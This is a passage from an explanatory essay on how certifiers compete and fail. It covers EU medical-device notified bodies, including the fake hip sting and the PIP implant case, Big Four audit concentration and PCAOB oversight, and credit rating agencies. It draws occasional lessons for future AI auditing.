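Europe has no central agency that approves medical devices. A manufacturer of a riskier device, such as an implant, goes to a notified body, which examines the design file and the manufacturer's quality system. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Under the law in force before 2017, national authorities appointed and supervised the notified bodies in their own countries. Manufacturers could choose any notified body and paid the one they chose.

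In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this system. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and sought certification for an invented all-metal hip implant. They modelled it on a real one that its maker had recalled in 2010. The file said that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. The journal's editor explained in *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012) that the reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies. They submitted a full application to one, in Slovakia. It was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit.

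According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), notified bodies competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. An official in the Czech Republic told reporters that his organisation was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. A Hungarian body said that its clients rarely, if ever, failed. Mesh Medical Device News Desk reports that only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the type of implant.

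Certificates cost between €2,750 and €50,000. All had the same legal effect, and surgeons saw the same CE mark whichever notified body had done the work. A body that charged more because it read the clinical evidence carefully was selling a level of review that manufacturers mostly did not want and patients could not see.

The test was limited because no notified body certified the hip and it covered only 14 bodies in five countries. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that its inquiry found the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate and made no offer. SGS, whose Budapest office had discussed how to market the hip, said its technical review would have caught the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. That may be true,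 but a reviewer who took the file seriously should have stopped at the metal ions, and the Slovak body went on to discuss the factory visit.

British MPs reached a similar view a week later. UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012) describes their shock that manufacturers were "forum shopping" for the least stringent regime. They wanted a public record of every approach a manufacturer makes to any notified body. Members of the notified bodies' trade association responded by voting to make a voluntary code of conduct compulsory for themselves.

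Problems remained after the code and the early reforms. The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* recounts how a Dutch journalist presented plastic fruit netting as a surgical mesh in 2015, with a false literature review. An Austrian notified body saw no problem with it.

### PIP and the missing gel

The other scandal involved TÜV Rheinland, one of the best-known certifiers in Europe. (TÜV SÜD, which assessed the dam at Brumadinho, is a separate company.) From 1997 TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. The approved design used a medical silicone gel called NuSil, but from October 2002 PIP secretly filled many implants with a cheaper gel of its own. TÜV Rheinland renewed the quality certificate in 2004 and 2007 and approved the implant's design in 2004 and 2009.

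French government inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons noticed that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing. About 300,000 women worldwide had the implants, according to *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (Jeanneaud, 2013). PIP went into liquidation within weeks, and its founder later received a four-year prison sentence. Since PIP had no money left, the victims sued the certifier.

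TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory regularly but announced their visits, so PIP hid its own gel before they came and showed them paperwork for the approved gel. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) records that in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The auditors had checked the purchasing department that year. An auditor who compared the purchasing records with the number of implants made would quickly have found the problem, although TÜV Rheinland disputes that the comparison was so simple, because PIP bought many materials for many products and kept stocks.

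TÜV Rheinland's main defence was that it had followed the rules for audits. Its lawyers cited ISO 17021, among other standards, and argued that a certifier had to make periodic visits and check samples of documents, but had no duty to reconcile a client's accounts unless something suggested that the devices were faulty. They added that reported ruptures had stayed at an average rate until 2007. The company's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), adds that the French courts had convicted PIP's managers of defrauding the company.

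If TÜV Rheinland's auditors did what the standard required, as that defence claims, an accreditor that inspected their files would have found nothing wrong. The number of small notified bodies of uneven quality can't explain the PIP case either, because TÜV Rheinland was large and famous. The weakness was that the auditors announced their visits and checked documents that the client had prepared.

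The courts took ten years to settle the principle. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women then faced having to repay their compensation. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must do whatever is necessary once they have evidence that a device may not comply. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the 2015 decision in 2018.

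The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), a case with 13,456 eligible claimants, and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each. The court reasoned that the gap between gel and implants called for further checks, and that unannounced visits would necessarily have exposed the fraud. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation accepted that the gap was an obvious anomaly, but it quashed part of the judgment because the lower court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from 2001, before the fraud began. It sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon.

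Final awards can be much larger than the provisional ones. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) gives an average of €16,555 for a group of 13 women. If all 13,456 claimants received that much, the total would be about €223 million. The 13 may not be typical, but sums of this size give a certifier a much stronger reason to look at purchasing records than the risk of losing one client's fees. The awards also came more than a decade after the audits, by which time the auditors may have left the certifier.

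### From 78 notified bodies to 18

The EU first responded by having experts from the European Commission and other member states join national authorities' inspections of notified bodies, starting in 2013. An inspector from another country has less reason than the national authority to go easy on a local employer. Some notified bodies gave up or lost all or part of their designation. By 2018 there were 58 notified bodies, according to PMLive's *Medical devices probe uncovers need for "drastic regulatory changes"*.

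The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further by requiring every notified body to apply again and pass a joint inspection. Each body needed enough clinical experts on its own staff to challenge a manufacturer's evidence, and had to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Manufacturers of implants generally had to supply more clinical data of their own instead of pointing to a similar device. Manufacturers still chose and paid their notified bodies, but they had to declare any earlier refusal or withdrawn application, which is a weaker version of the MPs' public record.

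The new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, and few notified bodies were ready. Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) how many bodies were designated under the regulation each year and how many certificates its own members had issued.

| End of year | Notified bodies designated | Certificates issued to date by Team-NB members |
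|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 13,953 |

By the end of 2022 these members had received 9,615 applications, about four for every certificate they had issued. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, which would have made it illegal to sell thousands of devices that hospitals used every day. In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers that had started the process until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. It has granted similar extensions for laboratory tests, which have their own regulation.

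OSHA had handled the same problem by letting UL continue certifying for five years while rivals qualified, and its deadline applied only to UL's recognition. The EU, by contrast, set deadlines for every notified body and every product at roughly the same time, before anyone knew how many notified bodies would pass. A government that made AI audits compulsory from a fixed date before approving many auditors would risk the same queue.

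The number of bodies has since recovered to about two-thirds of its 2012 level, but the work is very unevenly spread. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new regulations, six had issued between 300 and 1,000, and the median was 68. Since half of the members had issued 68 or fewer, and no others outside the top eight had issued more than 300, the eight largest must hold roughly two-thirds of the certificates or more. A manufacturer can choose from 52 bodies, but only a few may have experience with its kind of device.

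### What the extra scrutiny bought and cost

Certification is still slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies for devices and laboratory tests in March 2026. Where a device needed both a quality-system and a product certificate, 51% of the bodies that had issued them took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, 31% took 19 to 24 months, and 10% took longer. Manufacturers are partly responsible, since only 14 of 52 bodies found that more than half of the applications they received were complete.

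The same survey counted 989 refusals among 31,902 applications, or about 3%. Most refusals had little to do with safety, and the most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's designation and that the application was incomplete. This is weak evidence that reviews are either rigorous or lax, because a manufacturer may fix a fault or withdraw during an 18-month review without being refused.

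Certification probably became more rigorous. The weakest notified bodies had to improve or leave, reviewers now see more clinical evidence, and a body with a long queue has little need to please a client that threatens to go elsewhere. But most of this concerns effort and incentives, and any effect on patients will take years to appear in records of implant failures. Repeating the fake hip test on the redesignated bodies would be a quicker check, but nobody appears to have done it.

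The shortage has mixed effects on patients. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges. Some of those products may have been poor or redundant. Others were probably useful but sold in numbers too small to justify a new certificate, and doctors who treat children with heart defects have warned about losing specialised equipment for this reason. The extensions also keep many devices on sale under certificates from the old system, including any that a lenient notified body approved.

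The shortage hurt new devices most. The extensions let manufacturers keep selling products with old certificates while they waited for review, but the new products that might have replaced them could earn nothing in Europe until their reviews were over. Small companies find such a wait hardest to finance, and about 65% of the manufacturers in Team-NB's survey are small or very small. A large company can spread the cost of a clinical study and a regulatory department over many products.

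The shortage may be easing, or it may only have been postponed. In 2025 notified bodies cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their use of subcontractors by 21%, the first fall in more than ten years. They had hired for a rush that the extensions delayed. If manufacturers leave their work until shortly before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, the bodies could be short of reviewers again.

Political pressure now favours lighter checks. The Commission proposed a revision of the regulation in December 2025. In its July 2026 statement *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, objected that the revision would largely abolish unannounced audits. On 3 December 2026 it also criticised the position of the European Parliament's health committee, warning that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the EU's AI Act could create new risks for patients. The association's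 members would lose some of their income from audits, but the Aix court's judgment against one of them supports the objection about unannounced audits.

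## Company auditing and the Big Four

Company auditing is much more concentrated than the certification of medical devices. The law requires listed companies to hire an outside auditor, who checks the annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Investors rely on this opinion, but the company pays for it. Hundreds of firms audit companies, yet nearly all very large companies use one of the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC.

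### From eight firms to four

In the 1980s, eight firms could audit a large multinational. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, traces how they became four. Their clients were expanding abroad and wanted an auditor with offices wherever they had subsidiaries. KPMG formed in 1987, when Peat Marwick joined a firm with a large European network. Ernst & Whinney had a strong network around the Pacific and Arthur Young did not, so they merged in June 1989 to form what is now EY. Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross two months later, and Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998. As partnerships, the firms could not raise money by selling shares as SGS and Intertek did, so mergers also helped them pay for computer systems and training.

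The fifth survivor was Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as an official inquiry approached, and in March 2002 the US government charged the whole firm with obstructing justice. Many clients and partners left, and by the end of August Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but by then little of the firm remained.

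GAO studied 1,085 former Andersen clients and found that only about 13% moved to a firm outside the Big Four. Only one of these had assets above $5 billion. The four largest firms' share of the audit market, measured by their clients' sales, rose from 63% in 1988 to 99% in 2002. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration reached 2,566, close to the 2,500 that four equal firms would produce.

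The market for auditing large companies has barely changed since. The Big Four audit about 90% of the largest class of American listed companies, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). Voronoi's *The Big Four Has a 99.7% Market Share on S&P 500 Audits* (2024) bases that figure on their share of audit fees in the 2022 fiscal year. In Britain, they audited 87% of the 350 largest listed companies in 2024 and earned 98% of the fees, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the FRC, the country's audit regulator.

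Smaller companies have far more choice. In early 2024 Ideagen counted 239 firms auditing 6,607 companies registered in the United States, according to a summary in Ervine's *Public Company Auditors* (2024). In Britain, firms outside the Big Four raised their share of audits of "public interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, but earned only 9% of the fees. The Big Four gave up some of this work willingly. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Big Four Lose Listed Clients, Focus on Large Audits* (2026) reports that all four lost listed clients in the latest quarter while the total value of the companies they audited rose.

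### Why no fifth firm has emerged

Size is the most obvious barrier. In 2002 KPMG, the smallest of the four in the United States, had US revenue of $3.2 billion, while the next firm, Grant Thornton, had $400 million. If Grant Thornton had merged with the next 20 firms on GAO's list, the combined firm would have had revenue of about $2.6 billion, still less than KPMG's. A multinational needs hundreds of auditors in dozens of countries at the same time of year, and few firms can supply them.

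Liability discourages mid-sized firms from seeking very large audit clients. A firm that wins even one risks a lawsuit for more than its partners' combined capital. Many of the eight firms just below the Big Four told GAO that lawsuits and insurance costs made other kinds of growth more appealing.

Clients also want a name that investors recognise. In GAO's survey, 130 of 147 large companies would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. Companies that had chosen a Big Four auditor most often told Britain's Competition Commission that they did so for its size, geographic coverage and knowledge of their industry, according to PYMNTS's *U.S. Big Four influence could restrict competition in the audit market*. The commission also worried that many of the people who choose auditors had trained at the Big Four. Some banks required borrowers to use a Big Four auditor as a condition of their loan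 contracts, until the commission banned such clauses.

Consulting reduces the choice to fewer than four firms. An auditor may not sell certain services to a company it audits, because it could end up checking its own work or going easy on a good customer. Suppose a bank uses KPMG as its auditor, PwC for internal audits and EY to design its accounting software. It can switch only to Deloitte unless it first ends one of the other contracts, and Deloitte may not be a realistic option if it has few banking specialists. *Have second tier auditors impacted auditor concentration* points out that an accounting firm may also prefer to keep the client for consulting, which often pays better. By 2008, 82% of large American companies thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO says four accounting firms is enough* (2008).

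This evidence does not prove that the Big Four overcharge. GAO modeled a market in which clients care only about price and large firms can do large audits more cheaply. In the model, the Big Four audited 64% of the companies in the sample, close to their actual share of 62.2%. Lower costs alone could therefore explain most of the concentration, so removing the other barriers might not produce many new competitors for the largest audits.

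### What a large auditor has to lose

DeAngelo (1981) makes the best-known argument for large auditors in *Auditor size and audit quality*. An auditor spends a lot in its first year learning how a client works, and the client would find it costly to teach another auditor. The existing auditor can therefore charge more for each later audit than the audit costs. The client can threaten to take that profit away, which gives it some power over the auditor. But an auditor that gives in to one client risks losing the profit from all its other clients if anyone finds out, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose.

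A simple version of the argument is easy to write down. Let each of an auditor's *n* clients bring a profit of *r*. One client threatens to leave unless it gets a false opinion. If the auditor agrees, it keeps *r*, but there is a probability *p* that the truth comes out and it loses a fraction *f* of its other clients. Dishonesty costs more than it brings in when

p × f × (n − 1) × r > r, or p × f × (n − 1) > 1.

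Suppose an auditor can keep a client by lying, the chance of discovery is 10%, and a scandal would drive away half of its other clients. For a firm with 11 clients, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 times the profit from the client it keeps, so lying is profitable. For a firm with 101 clients, the expected loss is five times that profit, so lying is unprofitable. The argument also requires clients to be profitable. If easy entry pushed audit fees down to cost, a firm would lose little by losing its clients, so the barriers that protect the Big Four may also give them a reason to be honest.

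By this reasoning Andersen should have been very hard to corrupt. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, but this was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Yet when one of the firm's technical experts objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

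The equation treats the firm as a single person who weighs all the gains and losses. But although Enron was less than 1% of Andersen's business, it was the Houston office's most important client, and the partner in charge had built his career on it. TÜV SÜD's engineers were in a similar position with Vale in Brazil. Andersen may also have underestimated *f*. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over misleading audits of Waste Management, a refuse company, and continued much as before.

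DeAngelo was right that a large auditor can lose everything, though it is hard to say how much of Andersen's loss came from its reputation and how much from the indictment. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after it admitted the shredding, most of all those of its Houston clients. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) replied that other news, especially about energy companies, explained much of the fall. One case can't refute a claim about large auditors in general, but Andersen's shows that the size of the penalty matters little if the people signing the opinion don't expect to suffer it.

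### Whether concentration makes audits worse

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers look for signs of trouble in the audited accounts. A company's profit is the cash it earned plus "accruals", adjustments for things such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Many accruals depend on managers' judgement, so unusually large ones may mean that managers inflated the profit and the auditor let them. Other warning signs are a profit just above what stock analysts had forecast and a later "restatement", in which the company corrects accounts that the auditor had approved.

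In *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) compared American metropolitan areas from 2003 to 2009. Where a few firms held more of the local audit market, companies were more likely to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than to narrowly miss them. The researchers concluded that dominance had made auditors complacent.

Two other studies of American cities found the reverse. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that restatements were more common where auditors faced more competition. Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang (2013), in *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, used accruals to measure audit quality and found better audits in more concentrated cities. A plausible reason is that companies shop for lenient auditors, and *The existence and effect of competition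 in the audit market* explains that a company with few alternatives can't easily replace a strict one.

The broadest study, *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013), measures two kinds of concentration. It uses 55,408 annual accounts of Big Four clients in 42 countries, from 1999 to 2007. The first measure is the share of listed companies that the Big Four audited as a group, which averaged 59% and ranged from 17% in China to 93% in Hungary. The second is how unequally the Big Four's work was divided among them, measured by a Herfindahl index that is 0.25 if the four have equal shares and 1 if one firm has all the work. The United States scored 0.38, the lowest of the 42 countries, and Poland scored 0.98.

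The Big Four's clients had smaller accruals, were more willing to report a loss and recognised bad news sooner where the four firms together had a larger market share. They did worse on all three measures where one or two of the four dominated the others. Francis and colleagues suggest that the smaller firms in the group may lack the spare staff to bid for a dominant firm's largest clients, so the dominant firm has little risk of losing them.

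| Study | Where | Sign of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | US cities | Just beating forecasts | Worse with concentration |
| Newton and colleagues | US cities | Restatements | Better with concentration |
| Kallapur and colleagues | US cities | Accruals | Better with concentration |
| Francis and colleagues | 42 countries | Accruals, losses reported, early recognition of losses | Better if the Big Four dominate as a group, worse if one or two of them dominate the rest |

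An ordinary concentration index mixes the two effects. In a city where each of the Big Four has 25% of the market, the index is 2,500. In a city where one firm has 49% and 17 small firms have 3% each, it is 49² + 17 × 3² = 2,554. The two cities have nearly the same index, but Francis and colleagues' results suggest that audits would be better in the first. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because the three American studies used similar measures of concentration. They differ more in how they measured audit quality, and each measure has its own weakness. For example, restatements may be rare in a concentrated city because the audits are good, or because nobody has discovered the errors.

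These findings are also all correlations. Francis and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between countries, and their results held without the American data, but companies with careful managers may simply prefer the Big Four. Still, the evidence gives little support to the common assumption that a market with four large auditors must produce worse audits than one with twenty. A market in which one auditor is much larger than its rivals is more worrying.

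### The auditors' inspector

Before 2002, American accounting firms inspected one another. Shortly after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen published the result of its latest review, in which Deloitte had approved Andersen's quality-control system. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced these peer reviews for auditors of listed companies with an independent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private non-profit body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget.

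Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, even if the firm is foreign. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose mostly riskier audits, read the auditor's working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB publishes the faults they find in these audits, but it publishes criticisms of the firm's general quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. It can also fine a firm, bar an individual from auditing, or cancel a firm's registration, which stops it from auditing US-listed companies. Its largest fine so far was $25 million in 2024, for widespread cheating on training exams at KPMG's Dutch firm.

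Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Auditors therefore neither choose their inspector nor pay most of its costs, unlike certifiers, which usually pay their accreditors. This is the feature most worth copying in proposals for a similar board to oversee AI auditors, though it does not prevent every form of capture. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so that it could revise the files before the inspections. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019.

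Inspectors have recently found far fewer deficient audits at the Big Four. An audit is deficient if the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, which does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the four firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the four firms in 2025, so 8% is about 20 audits out of 256, and the fall is too large to be chance. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% that year.

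It is less clear that audits improved this much. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's acting chair credited the improvement to the firms' efforts. But the board's leadership changed during 2025, and inspectors may have become more lenient or picked easier files. The gap between the Big Four and the next two firms is better evidence, because the same inspectors examined both groups in the same year. It supports DeAngelo's view of large firms, although the Big Four may do better only because they can afford more specialists and internal checks.

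Oversight also pushed some auditors out of the market. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 audit firms, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had generally done worse in reviews and inspections than the small firms that stayed. The auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might not survive the next year. The PCAOB made the market more concentrated and probably more rigorous, much as the EU did when it made its notified bodies reapply.

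The same effect is less welcome when the departing firm is one of the few challengers. Grant Thornton retreated from large British audits after being fined for shortcomings in its work, and was trying to return in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026). British regulators now offer smaller firms that invest in quality control some relief from inspection while they grow. This may produce more competitors, but it eases inspection for a group of firms whose audits are weaker on average.

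The PCAOB's position is less secure than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the measure out of the final budget law. The SEC has since replaced most of the board, and one of the new members took office in August 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). That month the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It revised its plans for new rules after its first public consultation on them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). In November it created five enforcement units, including one for the global accounting networks and one for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).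 The board can still inspect and punish, but the SEC controls its members and its money, so a change of government can quickly alter how strict it is.

### Rotation, joint audits and limits on consulting

Since 2016, EU law has generally required large listed companies to change their auditor after ten years, or after up to 20 if they invite competing bids. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU. Rotation gives a new team the chance to find what the last one missed, and it limits how much future profit an auditor can protect by pleasing a client. But the new team knows less about the company. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s, and found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

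Auditor rotation has not helped smaller firms win audits of the largest companies. The FRC reports that 29 of Britain's 350 largest listed companies changed their auditor in 2024, and all 29 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

Since the 1960s, France has required many large companies to appoint two auditors, who divide the work and sign a joint opinion. This way, a smaller firm can learn to audit a multinational without doing the whole job, and the French firm Mazars grew into one of the Big Four's few European challengers. In Francis and colleagues' data, the Big Four audited 45% of French listed companies, against an average of 59% across all 42 countries. However, two auditors cost more, and each may rely on the other to find problems. In 2011, the European Commission considered requiring joint audits with at least one smaller firm, but it dropped the idea within months.

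Limits on consulting address capture more directly. Consulting grew from 11% of the large American firms' revenue in 1975 to 45% in 1998. Three of the Big Four then sold consulting businesses, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit. The ban makes it harder for a client to reward a lenient auditor with other work. But it covers only the companies a firm audits, and the firms have since rebuilt large consulting businesses, so many companies find that their possible new auditors have conflicts.

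Britain planned a milder version of the French system. Under "managed shared audit", a smaller firm would audit part of a large company alongside a Big Four firm. *Big Four continue to dominate audit market* (Hinks, 2023) reports that the government left the necessary bill out of its programme in 2023, and AB magazine's *Fingers in PIEs* reports that it has now shelved its audit reforms altogether. Of the remedies tried, joint audits are the most likely to have helped a challenger grow. Rotation and consulting limits may make auditors more independent, but they do so by ruling out some of the few firms a client can choose from.

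### Too few to punish

If one of the Big Four collapsed and the others shared its clients equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise from about 2,500 to 3,333. Many companies would then have only one possible new auditor, or none, after excluding firms with conflicts of interest. Both regulators and the firms know this. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in the United States. Prosecutors could have charged the firm, as they had charged Andersen, but settled for $456 million and a promise of good behaviour. They were widely thought to have settled partly because they feared leaving only three large firms.

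Even a short suspension can put an audit firm out of business. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate there, from most of its audit work for two months after some of its accountants had helped a cosmetics company falsify its accounts. Many clients left, and the firm closed the following year. Germany chose a milder penalty for EY, which had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company that had invented €1.9 billion of its cash. In 2023 the audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public interest entities for two years, but let it keep its existing clients.

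## Credit ratings and the economic theory of competing certifiers

Credit rating is even more concentrated than company auditing. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually on a scale from AAA (the safest) to D (in default). At the end of 2018, S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for more than 95% of outstanding ratings from agencies that the SEC recognises (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2020). Their share seems to have changed little since. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) cites a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,495 for 2008, compared with 2,566 for American auditors in 2002.

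These figures count ratings, many of which cover government debt, so they are a rough guide to who earns the fees. Smaller agencies also do better in some niches. Credit rating is unusually useful for studying certifiers because borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare an agency's ratings with what happened. This is much harder with audits.

### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published his first ratings of railway bonds in 1909, in a book he sold to investors. Investors remained the rating agencies' main customers for about six decades. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies and governments that issue bonds, and let everyone see the ratings for free. Becker and Milbourn (2011) mention in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that photocopying became cheap at the same time, so a single subscriber could supply many other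 investors. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 probably contributed too, because it frightened investors and made issuers keener to pay for ratings that would reassure them.

The fee is small compared with what a good rating can save the issuer. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500. On a $500 million bond, that is at most $212,500. If a better rating lowers the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the issuer saves $500,000 a year.

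Regulation gave issuers another reason to pay. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, which today means a rating below BBB−, the lowest "investment grade" rating. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings to decide how much capital securities dealers must hold. It had to specify whose ratings counted, and its staff chose the three dominant agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Similar rules came to cover insurers, pension funds and money market funds. A company whose bonds had no recognised rating lost many potential buyers, even if those buyers thought ratings were useless.

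Before recognizing a credit rating agency, the SEC looked for evidence that the market already accepted it nationally, but an agency could hardly win national acceptance without SEC recognition. MET Laboratories had faced a similar obstacle in electrical testing. By the end of 2000, mergers had absorbed the few newcomers that the SEC had recognized. A 2006 law made recognition easier to get, and ten agencies had it by 2008, but three of them still held more than 90% of the market.

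Regulatory recognition of a rating agency is valuable even when it adds no information. Doherty and colleagues describe research by Kisgen and Strahan on the Dominion Bond Rating Service, a Canadian agency that won SEC recognition. Borrowing then became cheaper for companies that Dominion already rated, although Dominion knew no more about them than before. Investors apparently valued the official status of its ratings.

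### The AAA mortgage securities

The agencies' worst failure involved securities built from home loans. Suppose a bank pools $1 billion of mortgages and sells claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the lower layers, worth $200 million, bear the first losses, so the top $800 million is safe unless more than 20% of the money is lost. That is very unlikely if homeowners default independently, but much more likely if falling house prices cause many to default together. The agencies relied heavily on data from years of rising prices and badly underestimated this risk. A US government inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

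Some of this was honest error, but the agencies also had poor incentives. S&P and Moody's rate almost all public American corporate bonds, using published accounts if necessary, so a company cannot avoid a harsh rating by refusing to pay. Becker and Milbourn point out that mortgage securities were different, because an issuer could prevent an agency from rating them by withholding the loan data. A few investment banks also arranged many of the deals, so an agency that annoyed one bank could lose a lot of work.

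The boom made matters worse because it raised current fees relative to what the agencies could expect to earn later. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and much of the growth came from complex securities. Doherty and colleagues cite a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large fraction of its income comes from rating simple assets.

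Even investors who relied on ratings didn't always want strict ones. A downgrade reduced the value of bonds they already owned, and a generous AAA rating let regulated investors earn a higher return while appearing to take little risk. In October 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, warned his board that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*.

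S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by federal and state authorities over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Neither lost its dominant position. Sikochi (2017) cites research by deHaan showing that investors relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis, although those ratings had not been worse beforehand. The agencies therefore lost some trust, but companies still needed ratings to sell their bonds.

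### What happened when rivals arrived

Fitch was a small agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew quickly, partly through mergers. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. But its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, road and water transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more where Fitch became a stronger competitor.

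They found that the two older agencies' ratings became worse in three ways. First, ratings rose. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. Second, ratings explained less of the variation in the interest rates that investors demanded on bonds. Third, S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. Companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings where Fitch had 13% of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31%.

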